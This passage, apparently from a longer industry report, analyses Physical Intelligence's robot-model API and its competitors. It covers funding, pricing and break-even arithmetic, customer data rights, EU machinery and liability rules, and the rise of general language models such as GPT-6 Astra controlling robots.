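| Dexmal | Ready-to-use model, fine-tuning, and training on corrections and failures | None for basic actions; demonstrations for harder tasks | Dexmal's cloud, with software on the robot to carry out movements | — | Launched 9 July 2026; upgraded 3 November |
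| Generalist GEN-1 | Model to fine-tune for each task | About 1 hour per task in the company's tests | — | — | Early partners since April 2026; others by email |
| Gemini Robotics | Model through an API | — | Google's cloud | — | API available by June 2026 |
| openpi | π0, π0-FAST and π0.5, with training code | 1–20 hours for many tasks with π0 | Customer's choice | Free, plus computing | Open weights since February 2025 |
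| NVIDIA GR00T | Models mainly for humanoid robots | Depends on the task | Customer's choice | Free, plus computing | Open weights for several versions |
| Runway Praxis-1 | World action model | — | Customer's choice after release | — | Selected partners since September 2026; open weights promised |

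## Why Physical Intelligence is opening its models

PI has let outsiders use its work almost from the start. Anyone can download π0 and π0.5, but developers have to apply to use the newer models in the Pi API. PI has widened access to its best models without releasing their weights.

### From papers to a service

Physical Intelligence presented π0 in October 2024 and released its weights in February 2025. At the time, it wrote that the robotics community would have to work together on the hardest remaining problems. It asked everyone who tried the model for feedback and hoped that people would publish larger datasets.

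Hausman gave a more practical reason in the Sequoia Capital interview. PI can't fully predict what a newly trained model will be able to do, so someone has to test it. If only PI's staff did the testing, they would limit how much anyone could learn. Once the models were public, people tried them on driving, surgical robots and farming, a wider range of uses than PI had imagined.

PI was already adapting its models for partners when it released π0. Ultra later used π0, π0.5 and π0.6 in turn. In the autumn of 2025, PI put a robot to useful work in a commercial setting. Hausman says the company had expected this to take about five years.

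Close partnerships presumably take a lot of PI's staff time, which limits how many companies it can help this way. With the API, customers do most of the work themselves. 钛媒体 says the service turns PI's own way of improving models into a product.

| Stage | Who could use the models | How PI learned from it |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, from October 2024 | PI | Its own tests |
| Open weights, from February 2025 | Anyone | Whatever users chose to report |
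| Partnerships, with results published in February 2026 | Selected companies | Joint work on real jobs, plus recordings from Weave and Ultra |
| API beta, from October 2026 | Early users and admitted applicants | Feedback and experience from early users; what PI keeps from uploads and requests is not public |

### The case for a shared model

Physical Intelligence gave its reasons for a service like this in a post called *The Physical Intelligence Layer* on 24 February 2026. The company complained that robotics had no ready-made model to call, and pointed out that parts of a robot system are still open research problems with no widely known recipe. A shared model would make it cheaper to try new uses and new kinds of robot.

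Physical Intelligence went further in its October announcement, arguing that fields such as construction and surgery each need an entire company even with a good model. PI thinks the task would be insurmountable if each of those companies also had to work out how to make robots intelligent.

How much a shared model saves depends on the cost of adapting it. In a hypothetical example, ten companies would each spend $30 million developing their own model, or $300 million in total. If one supplier instead spends $100 million on a shared model and each company spends $1 million adapting it, the total falls to $110 million. If each company has to spend $20 million adapting it, the total is back to $300 million. Sacra notes that a general model could spread development costs over many uses, but that PI would still have to pay for computing and for adapting the model to each customer.

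The best evidence that a model can be adapted with little new data comes from PI's household challenges, where a few hours of recordings per task were enough, but only for a model that already had PI's general robot training. The partner results are less useful here. Each partner's recordings helped with its own task, laundry for Weave and packing for Ultra, but PI has not shown that laundry recordings make a robot better at packing. If they don't, each new customer would add to PI's costs without helping the others much.

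### What PI gains

PI hears about problems with its open-weight models only from people who report them, but with the API it runs the training and receives the images that robots send while they work. It could in principle notice that a customer had retrained a model six times, or that a robot kept getting stuck at the same point. PI would still need the customer's test results, because judging whether the finished work was good enough would be harder.

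Outside users also bring tasks that PI would struggle to set up itself. It can buy robot arms and laundry, but it can't easily recreate a working construction site or dairy. PI's experiments with π0.7's training data suggest that such variety is worth the effort.

Hausman expects working robots to become the largest source of training data, eventually much bigger than the internet. He calls the cost of collecting it "basically negative", because the robots do valuable work while they record. A hundred robots working eight hours a day would take under two weeks to record 10,000 hours, as much as PI's own demonstrations for π0. A thousand would take about two months to match the half a million hours used to train Generalist's GEN-1.

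However, an hour of routine work usually improves a model less than an hour of varied demonstrations. A robot folding its five-thousandth white t-shirt mostly repeats examples the model has already trained on, and the useful data comes from rare mistakes and recoveries. The cost of collecting the data is also negative only for whoever earns money from the robot's work. If a laundry owns the robot, the laundry gets the income, and PI gets the recordings only if the laundry agrees to share them.

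### Learning from use is not a right to the data

PI's announcement contains no such agreement. PI says it learns from use "by understanding the potential and limitations of our current models". It could do that with only success rates and descriptions of failures. Sacra cautions that releasing open models does not automatically give PI a right to customers' training data.

Thinking Machines, another AI company, offers a fine-tuning service whose *Service Terms of Use* give it a limited licence to use, host and copy customers' datasets as needed to provide the service and comply with the law. With a clause like that, PI could train a laundry's own model on the laundry's recordings but would have no obvious right to add them to its next general model. A robot service would also need a rule for the images that robots send while they work, which might show employees or customers' belongings.

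PI may have given such terms to the companies it has admitted. Until it publishes them, a developer should ask separately about uploaded demonstrations, images from working robots and test results, because PI could treat each differently.

### How far the GPT-3 comparison goes

OpenAI opened its API for GPT-3 in June 2020, also with a waitlist, and dropped the waitlist on 18 November 2021. By then, it had tens of thousands of developers on its platform (OpenAI, 2021).

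OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 but offered GPT-3 only as a service, and PI has done much the same with its older and newer models. OpenAI reviewed developers' apps before they went live, and PI asks applicants what they plan to build. Both companies expected outsiders to find uses their own staff would not have thought of.

The biggest difference is how much work a new user has to do. As Lee explains, GPT-3 could translate, answer trivia questions and do many other jobs without training for each one. A developer could type in a request and see within seconds whether an idea had promise. With the Pi API, a developer typically needs a robot, recordings and a training run to find that out. The services from Dream Labs and Dexmal are closer to GPT-3's, because customers can try the basic model first.

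Safety is also harder for PI to handle centrally. OpenAI said it was able to end its waitlist because of progress on safeguards, including a free content filter, monitoring for misuse, and models that followed instructions better. One filter could serve every developer because GPT-3 always produced text. PI has no equivalent for every robot. The same arm movement may be harmless over an empty table and dangerous beside a person, so someone has to set limits and run tests for each machine and site.

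Serving many customers may also cost PI more than it cost OpenAI, which could run one copy of GPT-3 for many developers and process their requests together. If PI changes all the weights of a 5-billion-parameter model for each customer, every customer needs a separate copy of about 10 gigabytes, at two bytes per weight. PI can't process requests for different copies together, so a processor may sit partly idle when a customer has only one or two robots. Fine-tuning with LoRA would reduce the problem, because customers could share the frozen weights.

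For these reasons, the 17 months OpenAI took to go from launch to open access are a poor guide to how long PI's waitlist will last. Even if PI admitted everyone now, it could still have few customers with a working robot a month later.

Lee dates robotics' "GPT-3 moment" to RT-2, in July 2023. OpenAI took about two years to go from GPT-3 to ChatGPT, which anyone could use. Robotics has moved more slowly by this measure, since developers still had to record data for most useful robot jobs more than three years after RT-2.

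Chen Xiangyu, the graduate student whom 钛媒体 interviewed, instead compares PI to Momenta, a Chinese company that sells driving systems to several carmakers but doesn't make cars. This comparison seems closer, because cars, like robots, differ in their sensors and controls, and a mistake can hurt someone. If so, PI may end up with a modest number of large customers that each need a lot of engineering help, and fewer of the small developers who made GPT-3's API popular.

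### Funding before revenue

Investors have paid for PI's work so far. Sacra lists two funding rounds in 2024. Bloomberg's *Robotics Startup Physical Intelligence Valued at $5.6 Billion* (2025) reported a third, led by CapitalG, a growth fund of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Bloomberg's *AI Robotics Lab in Talks to Nab $1 Billion at $11 Billion* (2026) described late-March negotiations for the next round, and DefiLlama's *Physical Intelligence* (2026), a page on a financial data site, dates the deal to 21 May.

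| Date | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | $70 million | Not given |
| November 2024 | $400 million | $2.4 billion |
| November 2025 | $600 million | $5.6 billion |
| May 2026 | About $1.05 billion | $11.5 billion |
| October 2026 (talks) | At least $1 billion | About $20 billion |

The $11.5 billion figure comes from Bloomberg's later reporting, while DefiLlama gives $11 billion. The four completed rounds total about $2.1 billion. If the October deal went through at $20 billion, PI's valuation would have risen about eightfold in two years.

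According to Dina's summary of Bloomberg's 27 October report, existing investors Avenir and Lux Capital were in talks to lead the new round. People familiar with the company said that it had no revenue yet and that the API beta had increased investors' interest. That increase is plausible, since investors could see a product that PI could charge for later. But they can't have learned much from the beta about what customers would pay, because it was only two weeks old and had no public price. On 22 November, DefiLlama still listed the May round as PI's latest.

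Some of PI's backers are connected to its competitors. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini Robotics, and OpenAI, which invested in PI, is now hiring for robotics.

Skild AI, which also makes models for robots, was valued by investors at $14 billion in January 2026. In September it said its annual run-rate revenue had passed $100 million, as Dina reports. A run rate projects recent sales over a full year, so this means about $8 million a month. Skild's figure suggests that companies will pay for robot software, so PI's lack of revenue looks more like a choice or a delay than a sign that there is no market.

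PI could eventually charge for training and running models. Sacra suggests it could also collect a royalty on each robot built with its model. But free models and services from large technology companies could push prices down, and PI itself gives away two generations of models that are good enough for some jobs.

At Dream Labs' starting price of $3 an hour, PI would need about 33 million robot-hours a year to bring in $100 million. That equals roughly 16,700 robots working 2,000 hours each, or 3,800 running continuously. In February, Ultra said its robots were earning revenue and that it was scaling towards hundreds of deployments. To match Skild's figure from hourly fees alone, PI would need dozens of customers of that size or a much higher price.

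## Whether robot makers and users will depend on an outside model

PI can earn hourly fees only if robot makers keep paying for its model after trying it. In October, 钛媒体 asked people in China's robotics industry whether that would happen. They expected the Pi API to affect the whole industry, but not to take customers from rivals immediately. By then, many robot companies were also watching OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model released in September that can control robots without robot-specific training.

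### What an outside model saves

A robot model developer who writes under the pen name 硅基漫步 told 钛媒体 that hardware companies without their own model want to try PI's to see how much their robots can do with a stronger model before they spend money on a model team. He has his own model to compare with PI's, so he has little reason to exaggerate PI's appeal.

Li makes a similar argument from the user's side, that robot makers who know their machines and warehouse companies that know their work shouldn't have to become experts in training models first. Dexmal, which the article promotes, sells help with this, but the argument holds for most small companies. Good model builders are expensive. OpenAI was offering base salaries of up to $500,000 for some robotics jobs in September, according to 凤凰网科技's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026) ("After offering huge salaries, OpenAI suddenly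 disbands its robotics team").

A robot maker that can run several companies' models on the same machine with the same recordings can also bargain over price. 钛媒体 reports that leading Chinese model companies hesitate to open APIs partly because customers would use direct comparisons to push prices down. Chen Xiangyu, the graduate student, expects comparisons to put out of business the Chinese companies that raised money for robot models without the technical ability to build good ones.

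That would help customers at first, since they would stop paying for weak models. But if only two or three suppliers survived, robot makers would have fewer alternatives when one of them raised its prices. Several of 钛媒体's interviewees expect that only a few companies will end up able to build these models.

### Continuing fees and low wages

Jiabin, the Singapore-based founder, builds robot applications, so he would be one of the people paying for the API. He thinks robot makers will pay PI for tests but not necessarily for everyday use. A business that buys a robot has to cover the API fee for as long as the robot works. In China, wages in many workplaces are still low enough that replacing a person saves little, and a continuing fee could wipe out the saving. He also expects customers to pay extra for a reliable network connection.

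PI has not published a price, but Dream Labs advertises Dream-1 from $3 an hour. At that rate, a robot that works 2,000 hours a year, roughly one full-time job, costs $6,000 a year before hardware, supervision and failures. The wage at which this pays off depends on further assumptions, which are illustrative here:

- The robot costs $12,000, about the price of Almond's Axol with its base, cameras and computer, and lasts three years. That comes to $4,000 a year.
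- It works at half a person's speed, so it does 1,000 hours' worth of work a year.
- A person helps it 10 percent of the time, or 200 hours a year, and earns the same wage as the workers it replaces.

If W is the hourly wage, the robot breaks even when

1,000W = 6,000 + 4,000 + 200W

which gives a wage of $12.50. The table shows how this changes with the fee and the robot's speed.

| Model fee | Robot's speed | Break-even wage |
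|---|---|---|
| $3 an hour | Half a person's | $12.50 an hour |
| None | Half a person's | $5.00 an hour |
| $3 an hour | Same as a person's | $5.56 an hour |

Repairs, spoiled goods and the time spent recording demonstrations would raise all three figures. Jiabin's objection is still serious, because in this example the fee more than doubles the wage at which the robot is worth using. But doubling the robot's speed helps the customer almost as much as dropping the fee. A supplier whose model works faster or needs less help could therefore charge $3 an hour even where wages are fairly low.

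Dream Labs calls a company's purchase of a robot "a spreadsheet decision" and says the robot has to beat a person on cost, speed or reliability. It expects cheap robots for consumers and small teams to become popular first, because people will buy those for other reasons. That suits a company whose model works only on simple two-armed robots, but it suggests that Dream Labs doesn't expect $3 an hour to persuade many factories yet.

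A company that builds its own model to avoid the hourly fee has to pay for several people and a lot of computing. Just one salary at the top of OpenAI's range would roughly cover the hourly fees for 83 robots. A company with ten robots should probably rent, while one with thousands would have good reason to build its own. PI could therefore lose its most successful customers as they become large, unless it offers them lower prices.

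### Handing over recordings of failures

Customers fix a robot's mistakes through the Pi API by uploading recordings made in response to those mistakes. Gashero, a senior robotics engineer whom 钛媒体 interviewed, thinks this is a bad trade. Recordings from working robots, examples of failure and the written procedures for a site are often a robot company's most valuable possessions. If PI trains its general model on them, he argues, the company gives its advantage to a supplier that serves all its competitors.

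A laundry chain might spend months recording how to deal with inside-out shirts, stuck zips and tangled sleeves. If those recordings went into PI's next general model, a rival laundry could start with a robot that already handled many of these problems. The rival would save much of the work without ever seeing the recordings. This worry is realistic because PI has already trained a general model on recordings from its partners Weave and Ultra.

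Sharing data is a worse deal for companies that have more of it. If many laundries pooled their recordings, one that supplied 1 percent of them would benefit from the other 99 percent, while one that supplied 60 percent would give its rivals more than it got back. Gashero likewise expects the strongest companies, with the most sites, to be the least willing to hand over data. PI may therefore find it hardest to get recordings from the most experienced companies.

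A contract can deal with much of this, but only if the customer negotiates it before uploading anything. Stapp (2026), in *Who Owns What Robots Learn?*, an article in the trade magazine Automation World, points out that once data from one site blends into a shared model, there is no straightforward way to measure what that site contributed or to make the model unlearn it. Stapp recommends that contracts cover separately the original data, the right to train on it, the models made for a particular site, and the use of those models in operation.

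The laundry should therefore settle what happens to its fine-tuned model when the contract ends, as well as how PI may use its recordings. Stapp advises customers to get perpetual licences to site-specific material. Without such a licence, a laundry that left PI could take its recordings to another supplier but would have to train and test a new model.

Large buyers now negotiate such rights directly, according to Stapp. A start-up on PI's waitlist has much less bargaining power. European law gives it only limited help, since the EU Data Act affects who can access operational data but often leaves the model under the supplier's control. A laundry, for example, might be able to demand a copy of its data, but not a share of what PI's model learned from it.

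### Running the model on the customer's site

Some customers can't upload any data, whatever the contract says, for example because their cameras film unreleased products on a production line or people in a shop. According to 钛媒体, rival model companies are waiting to see whether PI will offer such customers a private installation.

O'Shei (2026), in the blog post *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*, goes further and calls the delays, bandwidth and connection risks of remote models unacceptable in industry. This is too sweeping, because PI's robots have done careful work with a delay of about 300 milliseconds, and early API users have run robots through the cloud on three continents. Confidentiality is a stronger reason to keep the model on site, because a faster connection doesn't keep data confidential.

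Models of π0.5's size already run on a server in the same building as the robot, so the main obstacles to a private installation are commercial. A customer that had the weights on its own server might copy them or keep using them after it stopped paying. PI offers the API partly to see how robots use its model, and it would see less of this with a private installation. Its staff would also have to support equipment they don't control. The installation would need to include training, because a factory that can't send out camera images can't upload demonstrations either.

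PI may also face competition here from companies that don't specialise in robots. Jiabin thinks general cloud companies such as Alibaba Cloud will be among the first to copy the Pi API, since they already train, host and charge for other people's models. They also have experience with customers who want dedicated servers, and could install an open robot model while PI is still deciding whether to release its weights.

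### Who pays when a task fails

When a robot fails, it may be hard to tell who is at fault. If the laundry's robot starts leaving collars crooked, PI may have updated the model, but someone may also have moved a camera, a gripper may have worn down, or the laundry may have started accepting a new kind of shirt. PI controls only the model updates, so it has good reason not to guarantee that shirts will be folded correctly.

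Physical Intelligence could still promise things within its control, such as response times, a fixed model version and a return to the old version when a new one does worse. The company that sells the finished robot could then guarantee the folding and include the cost of the remaining risk in its price.

Safety is a separate matter from bad folding, and it has established rules. ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. It has one part for robot manufacturers and another for integrators, the companies that turn a robot into a working installation. An integrator has to assess the whole installation, including the gripper, the objects it handles and the people nearby, then choose protective measures and check that they work. An integrator using a learned model should assume that the arm may move anywhere it can reach, at any speed its controller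 allows, and should therefore rely on limits that the model can't override.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which replaces an older directive, applies from 20 January 2027. It places the main duties on the manufacturer of the complete machine. That can be an integrator that sells an arm, a gripper and software as one product under its own name, or a laundry that builds such a machine for its own use. The manufacturer must assess the risks, document the design and declare that the machine meets the requirements. Renting the model from PI doesn't transfer these duties to PI.

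How the Regulation treats the model depends largely on whether people's safety relies on it. If a separate sensor stops the arm when someone comes close, PI's model only does the folding, and an update is acceptable as long as the robot stays within the limits of the original risk assessment. If the integrator relies on the model to notice people and slow the arm, an outside body may have to assess it, because the Regulation requires this for safety systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". It is unclear whether that wording covers a model whose weights stay the same until its supplier replaces them, so an integrator would do better to keep safety functions out of the model.

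Updates can also create new duties. The Regulation counts a software change as a substantial modification if the manufacturer did not plan for it and it adds a hazard, or increases a risk, enough to require new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change takes on a manufacturer's duties for the affected machine. An integrator can prepare by covering model updates in its risk assessment and testing each version before any customer's robot uses it, but only if PI announces updates in advance and lets the integrator stay on the old version during testing. The Regulation also requires machines to keep a record of safety software versions for five years after each upload, which is another reason to know which software is running.

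A new EU directive on product liability covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so a person injured by a robot may be able to claim against the model's supplier as well as the robot's maker. The directive does not cover a business's losses from a lost day's work or badly folded shirts, so the customer, the integrator and PI would have to divide those losses by contract.

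### Companies that make both the robot and the model

Companies that make both robots and models are the least threatened by the Pi API for now, according to 钛媒体's interviewees. They don't need PI's model, and they can keep their recordings private. Jiabin expects this advantage to shrink. For example, only a few companies in the world make one type of three-fingered hand with seven joints, but he thinks there could be more than ten next year. If good hands, motors, sensors and models all become easy to buy, he says, a company that makes both robots and models will be worth little more than a firm that assembles PCs from other companies' parts.

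The comparison with PCs fits robot parts better than robot models. PC makers could combine components because they fitted together in standard ways, but a robot model still needs recordings and tests on each new machine. A company that designs both the robot and the model can place the cameras where the model needs them and record data as soon as the first prototype moves.

At least one robot maker has given up an outside model. According to 凤凰网科技, the humanoid robot maker Figure began working with OpenAI in 2024, but the partnership ended in February 2025 and Figure turned to developing its own models. OpenAI also expanded its own robotics work, so a robot maker that depended on it would have seen its supplier becoming a competitor. Robot makers face less of this risk with PI as long as it keeps to its plan of not selling robots.

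Robot makers are also moving into PI's business. PYMNTS's *Robot Makers Find Their Next Payday in Their Own Software* (2026) reports that Serve Robotics has started selling connectivity and data tools to other robot companies, with Bedrock Robotics, the excavator company, as a launch customer. Palladyne AI sells its robot software through a collaboration with FANUC America, part of one of the largest makers of industrial robots. Agility Robotics charges buyers of its humanoid, Digit, for software and maintenance.

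A customer who buys a complete robot therefore still pays ongoing fees and depends on one supplier for both the body and the model. A laundry that gets its arm and model from different suppliers could replace either one.

PYMNTS also reports a pricing method that would suit customers who dislike hourly fees. Palladyne aims to license its drone-swarm software for 5 to 10 percent of a system's cost. At the same percentages, a license for a $19,000 humanoid, near the bottom of PYMNTS's price range, would cost $950 to $1,900. If the customer paid this only once, it would be less than four months of fees in the Dream Labs example.

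### General-purpose models that control robots

Robot makers may also end up depending on outside language models. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, Thijs Simonian, who worked on robotics at OpenAI, had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, and it improved the picture over several attempts. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that Astra specifies where the gripper should go, whereas earlier language models mostly gave instructions for a separate robot model to carry out. Astra briefly ranked first on the RoboDojo benchmark, ahead of π0.5.

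In October, NVIDIA published a larger comparison on RoboLab-120, a set of simulated object-handling tasks. Radar Digital's *OpenAI dissolves robotics team and redistributes researchers* (2026) reports that an agent running on Astra succeeded 74.8 percent of the time, compared with 51.0 percent for the best specialised model. The agent used OpenAI's coding software. When Astra produced the actions directly, its score fell to 66.3 percent, according to *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* ("OpenAI disbands its robotics team") by 宋思杭 (2026). That is still well above the specialised models' scores.

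The following month OpenAI disbanded its separate robotics team and moved the researchers to other groups, as Shao (2026) first reported in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*. The company told Fortune that it wanted to use its general models to speed up its robotics work.

Opinions in the industry partly follow what people sell. 数智前线's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) ("The Astra shock wave and the robot industry's 50 days") collects many of them. Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, says GPT-7 could solve the problem of robot intelligence next year. Unitree is best known for its hardware, so a powerful model from someone else would help it sell robots. Zhu Zheng, co-founder of the world-model company GigaAI, has more to lose, yet he thinks language-model companies may well swallow businesses like his within one or two years. Chen Boyuan, founder of the start-up 逆矩阵科技, argues that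 robots need a foundation model of their own. When he had GPT-6 pick up a cup with a gripper, it took 40 minutes to an hour.

Academic researchers are divided too. Williams quotes Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, who thinks one large model could both reason and move a robot well. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubts Astra will take over, because it reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is far too large to run on a robot. According to 数智前线, someone asked more than 100 researchers about this at IROS, a major robotics conference. About a third said robotics research was over, but the largest group saw general models as tools.

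Astra hasn't replaced specialised models in paid work because it is too slow and expensive. NVIDIA found that Astra needed an average of 18.56 seconds for each decision when it produced actions directly. π0.7 produces a chunk of actions in 38 milliseconds, which is nearly 500 times as fast. On a BMW production line where a robot has 37 seconds to load each part, Astra would have time for about two decisions. In a test by SenseTime and other organisations, Astra took more than four hours and $55 to put a pen in a pen holder.

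Precision is another weakness. Robocurve, the evaluator that also tried Dream-1, found that Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20. The puzzle piece has to be within a few millimetres of the right place, while the bowl allows a much larger error.

More recent models still have these gaps. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), published on 25 November, describes a test in which language models control a simulated humanoid with three-fingered hands. Each model gets five practice attempts per task, keeps only the notes and code it writes, and then has to do the task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks, with perfect scores on a toy piano, an abacus and fitting parts on a conveyor. But no model got any laundry into the washing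 machine, and in 90 attempts the models put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack.

These failures may not last. OpenAI did not optimise GPT-6 for handling objects, and some people in the industry expect recordings of physical work to fix much of the problem. OpenAI has been collecting such recordings, and 凤凰网科技 reports that about 100 people worked in shifts at OpenAI's San Francisco data laboratory at the start of the year. Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, sees more lasting value in specialised companies. According to O'Shei's summary of his comments to Fortune, companies on factory floors gather site-specific data that general datasets can't reproduce.

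If Tedrake is right, whoever holds the factory data is protected, and that may be the robot maker or its customer rather than PI. A company that keeps its recordings and test results could use them to adapt PI's model this year and a general model later, but it would find switching much harder if it left everything in a supplier's system.

A general model could also supervise a specialised one. In tests by SenseTime and its partners, the robot succeeded 5.83 percent of the time when Astra gave a VLA a series of smaller goals. Success rose to 25.83 percent, without new recordings or training, when Astra instead reviewed four possible actions from the VLA before the robot moved. However, when NVIDIA had Astra review actions, a single attempt cost $17.72. At that price, a laundry that folds 500 shirts a day would pay $8,860 a day for supervision.

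General models are already more affordable for work done off the robot, where speed matters less. NVIDIA calculated that Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, costs about $88.50 to label an hour of robot video. Labelling 200 shirt demonstrations, which total 2.5 hours of video, would cost about $220. The laundry could pay OpenAI for that once and still use PI's much faster model to fold the shirts.
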